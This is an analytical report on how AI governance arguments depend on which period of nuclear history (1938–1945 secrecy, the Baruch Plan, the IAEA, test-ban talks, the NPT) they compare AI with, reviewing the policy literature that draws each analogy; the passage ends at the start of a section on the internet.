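# Choosing which historical stage of a technology to compare with AI today

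## What it means to compare AI with a technology at a given date

People who argue about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with an earlier technology, and their conclusions can depend on which year of that technology's history they choose. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which failed. In 1968 states began to sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has held up fairly well. A government that compares AI today with nuclear technology in 1946 has reason to doubt that rivals will sign an agreement soon, but if it chooses 1968 instead, it has reason to start drafting one.

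People make both kinds of comparison. Those who want to race compare AI today with nuclear technology in roughly 1942 to 1945. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international rules look instead to the years from 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began promoting and inspecting civilian nuclear work, to 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect.

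People often compare AI with a technology without giving a date. In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat running for UN secretary-general, called for countries to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). A remark to a news agency needn't be precise, but without a date it's not clear what she was recommending, because the rules on nuclear weapons have changed over time. In 1946 there were no international rules. After 1970 five states kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most others promised not to acquire any. Since then, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the United States has left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019, and Russia has suspended its part in New START, which limited long-range arsenals, in 2023. New START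 expired in February 2026.

### Terms

A historical analogy is an inference from a past case to a present one. Because the two cases are alike in some respects, what happened in the past is some evidence about what will happen, or what would work, in the present. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons that people have made for AI, likewise defines an analogy partly by its predictive or explanatory effect. Analogies can also influence which policies people favor without fully determining their choice. The review cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order measures more often than people who read about it as a "virus", though a majority of the "virus" readers recommended them too.

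In this report, a precedent is an earlier technology together with the history of how people governed it. A stage is a period in that history, marked by how developed, how widespread and how regulated the technology was. These three things change at different rates. Between 1946 and 1956, nuclear weapons became far more powerful and the number of states that had them rose from one to three, while international regulation barely changed.

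When AI is compared with a technology at a given date, the year is only shorthand for a stage in that technology's development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper, dates the NPT to 1967, which is a year too early. The error doesn't affect the comparison, because 1967 and 1968 belong to the same stage. Dating the treaty to 1957 would matter a great deal, because it would put the treaty in a different stage.

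Many comparisons use a feature matrix, a table that scores AI and several precedents on the same list of characteristics. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) reasons from features in this way. Vermeer suggests an international structure like the one for nuclear technology if a kind of AI threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. If it poses little risk, looser governance like the internet's may be enough. AI that is very risky but easy to acquire looks more like genetic engineering.

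Scoring technologies in a table is a sensible way to choose between precedents, but each score applies to a particular date, which is usually unstated. For example, one state had nuclear weapons in 1946, and five had them in 1968. Whether anyone can monitor the physical assets is even harder to score, because uranium was as tangible in 1946 as it was later, but international inspectors did not yet exist. AI's scores also depend on the date, so a score for the AI of 2023 may be wrong for the AI of 2026.

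Present matching compares AI as it is now with the precedent when it was equally developed. Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* describes policymakers, experts and journalists doing roughly this when they liken the current state of AI to that of nuclear technology in the 1940s. Endpoint matching compares what people expect AI to become with the precedent in its mature form. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* does this in a scenario where humanity puts off superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040 and deliberately enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name echoes mutually assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a first strike. That condition belongs to the mature stage of nuclear weapons and did not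 yet exist in 1946.

Two people can therefore agree that nuclear technology is the right precedent, and on the facts of its history, but still compare today's AI with nuclear technology at dates decades apart.

### The dates that researchers have picked

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". Hatz selected works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, then added others from their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only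 proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

These filters suit a review of lessons, but they also mean that nearly everyone in the sample thought nuclear history was worth studying to learn about AI. The sample can therefore show how people use the analogy, but it provides little evidence of how often the analogy misleads them.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

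- The early development and governance of a transformative technology. Several of these works study 1938 to 1945, between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory. Others follow the attempts at international control up to about 1951.
- International security and strategy. Here researchers borrow from deterrence theory and from Cold War competition, including the space race.
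- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model, and some works turn to arms treaties such as the one on intermediate-range missiles.
- Domestic safety regulation. These works look at how countries regulate nuclear power plants: who has to show that a plant is safe, who pays after an accident, how operators report near misses.

The areas are defined by problem rather than by date, but they draw on different periods of the history. A researcher who asks how to license a dangerous product is unlikely to look to 1946, when there were no commercial reactors to license. To some extent, researchers settle on a date when they choose a question, before they have considered what stage AI has reached.

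Hatz also finds that authors sometimes compare AI with a specific moment in nuclear history rather than with nuclear technology in general. Some choose the birth of the nuclear age, when scientists raised early warnings. Others choose the period around President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. The favoured moments seem to have shifted to later periods. Earlier works in the sample, such as Grace's 2015 study of the physicist Leo Szilard and Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, tended to analyse the 1940s. More recent works tend to draw on later stages, such as the IAEA, the NPT and the arms control treaties.

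Hatz suggests that the shift reflects AI's rapid development and warns that "the most relevant analogy might shift faster than the research cycle". The warning seems right, because even quick academic publishing is slow compared with AI development. Hatz's manuscript, for example, is dated August 2025, and the handbook containing the chapter came out in 2026.

The explanation is less certain. Hatz calls the shift "apparent" and does not count works by year and period, and some early works on military AI already drew on nuclear strategy. Hatz supposes that the recent interest in domestic safety regulation may come from policy initiatives such as the EU's AI Act, which created a demand for practical advice. Interest in the IAEA and the NPT could have a similar cause. If so, researchers moved to later dates because officials began asking for institutions, and the move is weak evidence that AI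 itself has reached a later stage.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) draw on two stages of nuclear history without settling on either. They consider a non-proliferation regime with added norms of use, which they call "NPT+" and base on the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also revive an idea from the plans of the early nuclear era, an international monopoly in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is more feasible.

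### How exact the date has to be

How much any of this matters depends on what the analogy is for. The most criticized use is as a policy template, where someone proposes a version of a past rule or institution for AI. Hatz's central finding is that the 43 works also use nuclear history in ways that need much less similarity. They take concepts from it, such as deterrence, and warnings about what fails. They also use it to widen the range of options that people will discuss. If serious people in the 1940s could propose handing atomic energy to an international body, a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

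The date matters most when the older technology is used as a template. Under Article III of the NPT, parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states unless IAEA safeguards apply there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that fail to meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The nuclear rule relied on several conditions that existed by 1968 but not in 1946. An inspection agency had been running for eleven years. The two superpowers could each devastate the other, and both had come to want fewer nuclear states. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 work that Hatz reviews, think this last condition made the treaty possible.

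The 2025 proposal calls for the missing agency to be set up, but it can't create the shared interest that way. If AI's politics today are closer to those of 1946, even an excellently drafted agreement would fail or have to wait. McNamara estimates that it took about 25 years to get from the arrival of nuclear weapons to a working non-proliferation framework. Anyone who copies the treaty should say whether AI is at the beginning of such a period or near its end.

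The usual objections to the nuclear analogy are also strongest here. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs so fundamentally from nuclear technology that basing policy on the comparison is a conceptual mistake. Participants in a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) stressed that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies drive AI research. Choosing a different date does little to answer either objection, because nuclear technology was never general-purpose and never began as a consumer product.

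But some objections also get a date wrong. Hatz reports that critics of an "IAEA for AI" say the world lacks the agreement about AI's risks that it had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved thought they could not prevent it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. So the critics are comparing AI today with a consensus that formed later than they suppose. Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints, which would rule out the pure template at any date.

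A warning drawn from history depends less on matching AI to a particular date. Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, another of the works in Hatz's review, describes how Soviet spies got through its security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems in the hope that secrecy will give them time, because rivals would be close behind. This argument can hold even if AI today is not at the stage the bomb had reached in 1944, as long as AI secrets are no easier to keep than the bomb's were. The differences between the cases strengthen the argument, because a commercial laboratory with ordinary staff turnover will probably keep secrets less well than a wartime military project did.

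A warning can still become less relevant as circumstances change. The Baruch Plan's failure suggests that rivals will reject a scheme that appears to lock in the leader's advantage. That applies as long as there is a clear leader and a suspicious rival, but it would apply less to two evenly matched powers that feared the same thing.

Concepts are also easy to apply across periods, because a concept can be useful even where its conditions don't hold. Someone who knows that deterrence needs each side to be able to hurt the other can ask whether that is true of AI powers yet, and will learn something even if the answer is no. Using history to widen the options requires even less, only that people once took the idea seriously. The date matters again when someone also claims that there is a chance to act on the idea now. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals were taken seriously between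 1944 and 1951 because of the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of international crisis. The claim that AI has created a similar opportunity is a claim about a stage, so it needs the same evidence as a template would.

In practice people switch between these uses, often within a page. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, takes from the Baruch Plan a warning that states resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be in humanity's interest. It then takes something close to a template from the US-Soviet arms limitation talks that began in 1969, in which states start with verification measures that build trust and deepen their commitments afterwards. Both ideas are reasonable. The warning would still hold if the essay were wrong by a fair amount about where AI stands, but the template depends on the powers concerned being as ready to talk as Washington and Moscow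 were by 1969, and the essay gives no argument that they are.

A comparison used to support a policy is best done in four steps. The first is to study the precedent date by date before deciding which date AI resembles, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the year that suits the conclusion. The second is to separate the technology's maturity from the politics of the time. A plan that failed in 1946 may have failed because the technology was young or because the Cold War was beginning, and these explanations have different implications for AI. The third is to place AI on the timeline and decide whether to match its present state or its expected endpoint. The last is to score the precedent at several dates, not just the chosen one. If the recommendation changes when the date moves by a few years, it needs a separate argument for the chosen date.

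## Nuclear technology before, in and after 1946

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may be referring to any of at least five periods, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the strengthening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s. The periods differ in who held the technology, what harm people had seen, what outsiders could inspect and what governments had agreed. Writers on AI have used each one to support a different policy.

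### 1938 to 1945: secrecy and the race for a bomb

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Hahn published the result almost at once. Nobody had a nuclear weapon, the discovery had harmed no one, and there was little to inspect beyond a few laboratories. But the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that fission could lead to a weapon. He had realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction would grow exponentially if each step released enough neutrons to set off more than one further step, and he had told very few people. Early in 1939 he began asking other physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions.

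Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that, after the news of fission came out, three physicists independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week. By March 1939, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each found that fission released about two neutrons for every one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold off publishing, but Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* in March and April. A week after the second paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

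Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot-Curie refused, apparently because someone had sent a letter to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Physicists then went on publishing fairly freely for another year, possibly because of the timing of that letter.

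In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), Szilard got many sensitive results withheld and probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace thinks the effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's paper. Ord gives Szilard more credit for what he did later, when he stopped Fermi from publishing on the use of graphite in reactors, blocked an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb, and helped push the United States towards systematic censorship. So the basic idea got out within about four months of the discovery of fission, but some of the technical results stayed secret for longer. However, Soviet scientists noticed in 1940 that prominent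 names had vanished from the journals, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, placed AI at about this stage in a 2023 article for Asterisk. He wrote that scientists at the frontier could see that harm was possible, but that nobody knew what form it would take.

Ord is more interested in the later war years. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and hid its main laboratory, Los Alamos, in the desert, yet Soviet spies learned most of its important secrets. The Soviets had a summary of Britain's early bomb research in September 1941, at about the same time as American scientists. They learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and in October 1945 they received a very detailed description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Ord estimates that even with security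 as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, which is why he wants developers to start safety work early. He admits that only the Soviets spied this well, and that communist sympathisers abroad gave them an unusual supply of recruits.

The Soviet case also shows how long it can take to turn a stolen design into a weapon. The Soviet Union had the detailed description in October 1945 but did not test its first bomb until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Estimates of the time saved by spying range from one to two years. A rival that stole an AI company's ideas but lacked the chips to use them would also be delayed. Copying the trained model itself would give the rival something much nearer to a finished product, so Ord's argument is stronger for that kind of theft than the nuclear history suggests.

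The policy people most often draw from these years is a state-led race. The congressional commission and the energy secretary have called for a new Manhattan Project, and CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* argues for giving the army a central part again, since soldiers built and guarded the secret cities where the scientists worked. Gibbons argued in September 2026 that the Manhattan Project framing is one way nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a crash programme is unlikely to provide either. She does keep the comparison between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that criminals might later use to harm millions of people.

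A commentator in the South China Morning Post objects on different grounds. Washington owned the Manhattan Project and private firms worked for it, whereas its present plans for AI rely on resources that belong to technology companies. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy how the project was organised, but it matters less to someone who only wants the government to spend a lot of money quickly.

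The wartime history also complicates the case for racing. The American and British programmes began largely out of fear of a German bomb, but the Allies did very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in 1944. The German programme turned out to have made little progress. A government that thinks AI today is where nuclear technology was in 1942 should find out how close its rival is before it decides how fast to go.

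### 1944 to 1946: three plans for international control

By the end of 1945 people around the world knew what atomic bombs did to a city, and only the United States had any. It still had fewer than 20 in 1947. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the attempts to put the technology under international authority, which began before the first test. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks. Two months later the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

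In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed moving in stages. States would first share basic science through a UN agency, then admit UN inspectors while they exchanged more sensitive information, and only at the end would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to a UN commission to study the problem, which was the only thing the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in the whole period. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

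The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department, went further. It assumed that inspection alone would not work, because a state could run a weapons programme behind a civilian one. The UN would therefore create an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and to run every activity with military uses. States would close their own dangerous facilities and keep only peaceful ones, under licence and inspection. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over information first, then facilities, and finally its bombs, with no date fixed for it to stop making more. The plan also called for supplying power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use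 in a weapon, but making such fuel is not technically possible.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American proposal, changed it before taking it to the UN in June. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, called for swift and certain punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and returned mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets first, and the United States could then have withdrawn having given up very little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets held only two bargaining cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

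Andrei Gromyko responded for the Soviet Union on 19 June by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Two UN committees would organise the exchange of information and check compliance, but the veto would remain, and each country would set its own penalties. The United States, the only state with bombs, would have disarmed before anyone could check what other states were doing. Historians doubt that the Soviet Union expected the United States to accept.

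The plans differed most over who had to give something up first. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposal, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post, negotiations continued until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the effort would have failed even with better diplomacy. Any monitoring strict enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet weapon after Hiroshima. Many officials in Washington saw no urgency because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. A popular joke there was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Even in 1949, months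 before the first Soviet test, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to Robichaud.

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from this history. The most hopeful is that radical proposals can get a serious hearing in a crisis, though they warn that the support can be shallow. Baruch's team backed international control only as long as it required no real concession, but Zaidi and Dafoe still think such hard-headed supporters may be indispensable. Scientists had great influence over the proposals but much less over what politicians did with them. Secrecy and security worries persisted throughout the debate and easily alarmed a public that might otherwise have pressed for cooperation. Cooperation was also risky, since even talking could reveal how few bombs the Americans had.

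Much of what happened in 1946 was muddle. Truman picked Baruch mainly because Congress would accept him. Baruch rewrote the report partly out of vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and then spent months fighting over a veto that would have meant nothing once a treaty had broken down. Meanwhile, Congress was arguing over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. Zaidi and Dafoe find that this quarrel made the international debate more partisan and took up the scientists' time. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, October 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The events of 1946 partly support this, at least as an argument against doing both at once.

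Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period is a single observation, which one large shock could have changed, so they would rather learn from how people reasoned at the time than from the result. For AI, that favours modest conclusions, such as the warning by Boudreaux and colleagues, reported by Hatz, against locking in one country's lead. An AI agreement that obliged China to open its data centres before the United States gave anything up would repeat the sequence in Baruch's plan, and its drafters could reasonably expect China to refuse, as the Soviet Union did. The plan's failure is much weaker evidence about a proposal in which both sides take equal steps, because nobody made one in 1946.

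### 1953 to 1957: Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

After international control failed, both sides built more and larger weapons. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb the next month. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan than Baruch's, in which countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and an international agency would monitor how they used it.

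That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, it does not own the world's uranium. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a state declares which materials and facilities inspectors may see, and the agency cannot impose conditions that the state has not accepted. The nuclear powers did not have to give up any weapons. The plan probably succeeded because it required little of them and offered something to other states.

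*AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) credits Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme with making the world safer, because it led to inspections, the IAEA and eventually the NPT. Roberts thought AI had reached a similar point and wanted the United States to build a framework for military AI. But according to Robichaud, the programme also sped up the spread of facilities that could make bomb fuel, and from the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since the programme created an inspectorate but also gave it more facilities to monitor. Whether the programme was worthwhile depends on how many of those countries would have acquired the technology anyway.

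Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from this stage. In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need such a body eventually. Law and Ho (2024), reviewed by Hatz, also look to nuclear governance for lessons. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name and structure from Eisenhower. As Hatz describes it, participating states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and restricting the supply of essential inputs, chiefly advanced chips, to states that stay out.

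The third commitment came later than Atoms for Peace, which Washington used to extend its influence by supplying technology. The main exporters did not coordinate their restrictions until 1974. O'Keefe in effect combines the technology sharing of 1953 with controls introduced two decades later, after countries had shown what they could do with the help. The combination may well improve on the original, but the original's success is weak evidence for it, since states joined the IAEA before the stricter terms existed.

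Robichaud also objects that nuclear inspectors can do their job because experts agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities lead towards a bomb. No such agreement exists about AI, and people who worry about its safety are as concerned about civilian systems as about military ones. Eisenhower's bargain needed a line between peaceful and military uses. That line was clear enough to write into an agreement, although the spread of fuel plants showed that it was never clean.

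### 1958 to 1963: the test-ban talks

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. France became the fourth nuclear power in February 1960. By then the superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads between them, and the public was worried about fallout from tests. In October 1962 the Cuban Missile Crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

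Inspection was the main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake without an on-site inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological calculations, about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate, weighed against how much an inspector might see that had nothing to do with tests. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the text of the treaty. They eventually signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

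Daley applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing on the chips covered, and would allow monitoring of it. A joint secretariat would compare records from data centres with inventories of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep developing AI without either being taken by surprise. Some chips might even be able to prove how they had been used without revealing the details of the training. Daley still expects the old problem to return in a worse form, because each additional assurance may expose something valuable, and AI that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting other secrets from the same records.

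He takes a way of thinking about verification from arms control, but does not assume that the two countries want what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. If one country expects a lead in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to warn the other about anything.

The treaty that the negotiators did get suggests agreeing first on whatever each side can check from outside. For AI this would probably mean very large training runs, since they need data centres that are hard to hide. But after the treaty, testing continued underground and arsenals kept growing, and an AI agreement of this kind could likewise shift effort into smaller runs or better algorithms that nobody was monitoring.

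In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, Ferguson (2026) uses the same years to argue for détente, a deliberate easing of rivalry, between the United States and China. He sees two uncontrolled races, one between AI companies and one between the superpowers. The first reminds him of the mafia wars of the late 1950s. He thinks the second is heading for a crisis over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, much as the nuclear arms race led to the Cuban missile crisis. He wants the companies to bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He then wants the two governments to agree on arms control for AI, including a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic system that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software.

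Ferguson draws on more than one stage. He also writes that the world is entering a period like August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. The proliferation regime he wants to imitate dates from the late 1960s, and détente from the 1970s. These stages call for different policies. Two nuclear powers had a fairly good reason to negotiate in 1962 because they had just frightened each other badly. Negotiations failed in 1946, when only one power had the weapon.

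Ferguson accepts that the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up. He thinks China should want to talk sooner, because it is behind and therefore exposed to an American strike, and because American leaders now show less restraint than Truman did. But the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe describe American generals who favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for Washington to threaten one. Stalin kept building his bomb anyway. Ferguson himself fears that China may respond to its weakness by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, which a government about to sign a treaty would be unlikely to do.

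The two monopolies also differ in length. The American one lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, while Ferguson reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months. If that is typical, an AI monopoly could end before anyone had finished negotiating about it, and Ferguson's case for détente would then rest on the more equal rivalry that followed.

### 1968 and after: the treaty and its repairs

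In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states by 1973 and many more soon afterwards as costs fell. Robichaud notes that nearly all forecasts between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons, and all but South Africa, which dismantled its six warheads in 1989, still have them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up.

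The NPT explains only part of the difference. The forecasts were also wrong because analysts assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so, when most of the countries that could have built one decided it was not worthwhile. Many had protection from a superpower, which pressed its allies not to build their own weapons. The treaty helped to make not building a bomb normal, and it gave countries some assurance that their neighbours weren't building one either.

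The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating seriously in 1965, the year after China's first test. Under the 1968 treaty, states that had already tested weapons promised not to help others get them. The rest promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return, they got help with civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

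The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a poor early record, and Robichaud compares it in those years to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967, so there were six nuclear powers when the treaty opened for signature, though governments publicly acknowledged only five.

To explain why the superpowers could agree on this after failing in 1946, Boudreaux and colleagues point to the mutual vulnerability and shared interest that had developed since then. Hatz reports that they infer a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability between them would mean. Zaidi and Dafoe independently list equal military power among the things that might have saved the 1946 talks, which gives the explanation some support. But the explanation rests on comparing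 two cases that differed in many other ways. By 1968 Stalin was dead, the IAEA had inspectors, and the test-ban treaty had shown that Moscow and Washington could reach an agreement.

Someone who accepts Boudreaux's explanation may try to create the missing condition. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power threatens to attack the infrastructure that the others' AI needs, to deter them from a bid for dominance. It is unclear whether states would believe such threats. If they did, AI politics might look more like nuclear politics in 1968 than in 1946 in this one respect, without any change in the technology itself.

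The NPT's later history is more encouraging than its beginning. In 1974 India, which had not signed, tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and the CIA soon listed ten more countries that might follow. Exporters responded that year with a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. NPT membership rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. The existing rules had let inspectors check little beyond what a state declared. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives them more information and quicker access, and about 140 states have voluntarily accepted it.

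Robichaud concludes that people should not despair if the first rules for AI look too weak, because governments can strengthen them after a warning. This is probably the most useful lesson of the later period, and it suits AI better than copying the 1968 treaty would. But strengthening the nuclear rules took about three decades, and the warnings were mild. India's test killed nobody, and coalition forces and inspectors stopped Iraq before it had a bomb. Signing weak rules and improving them later works only if the first serious failure is survivable and leaves time to react, and nobody knows whether that will be true of AI.

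An AI treaty would also have to define what it counts. In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn point out that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old bomb changes its position in the world. AI comes in degrees, and companies profit by spreading it. The drafters of the NPT could sort states by whether they had carried out a nuclear test, a single event that others can detect. An AI treaty would need a threshold, perhaps an amount of computing, as in Daley's example, and someone would have to keep revising it. Robichaud thinks computing power could be AI's equivalent of enriched uranium, because the largest server clusters are visible, though inspectors would struggle to tell good uses from bad.

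The NPT also did little about the states that already had weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 of them. The treaty is a reasonable place to look for ideas if someone mainly fears that terrorists or small states will get dangerous AI. Someone who fears what the leading companies and governments will build next would learn more from the arms-limitation talks of the 1970s or the failed plans of 1946.

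| Date | State of the technology | Outcome | AI policy that people infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1945 | Fission discovered; no working bomb until July 1945 | Voluntary secrecy broke down; Soviet spies obtained the design | Race through a state-led project; or start safety work now, because secrets leak (Ord) |
| 1944–1946 | One nuclear power with very few bombs | UN commission created; American and Soviet plans both failed | Consider radical options, but avoid schemes that lock in the leader's advantage |
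| 1953–1957 | Three nuclear powers; hydrogen bombs; civilian technology spreading | IAEA founded, with limited powers to inspect | Share AI's benefits in return for safety commitments (O'Keefe) |
| 1958–1963 | Four nuclear powers; more than 10,000 warheads | Test ban that left out underground tests | Settle how much uncertainty is tolerable (Daley); seek détente with China (Ferguson) |
| 1968 onwards | Five declared nuclear powers and one secret one; many more states able to build a bomb | NPT, weak at first, with stricter rules after 1974 and 1991 | Begin with weak rules and strengthen them (Robichaud); or expect no broad deal until the major powers share an idea of stability (Boudreaux) |

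## The internet in 1995 and at other dates

People who want governments to do a lot about AI, whether through a crash programme or a treaty, tend to compare it with nuclear history. Those who want governments to hold back tend to prefer the internet, particularly around 1995, when the United States turned its main network over to private companies and then regulated them very lightly. But the internet was about twenty years old by then and has had thirty more years since. Someone who compares AI with the internet of 1988 or 2018 will probably want different rules for AI.

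### How the hands-off policy came about

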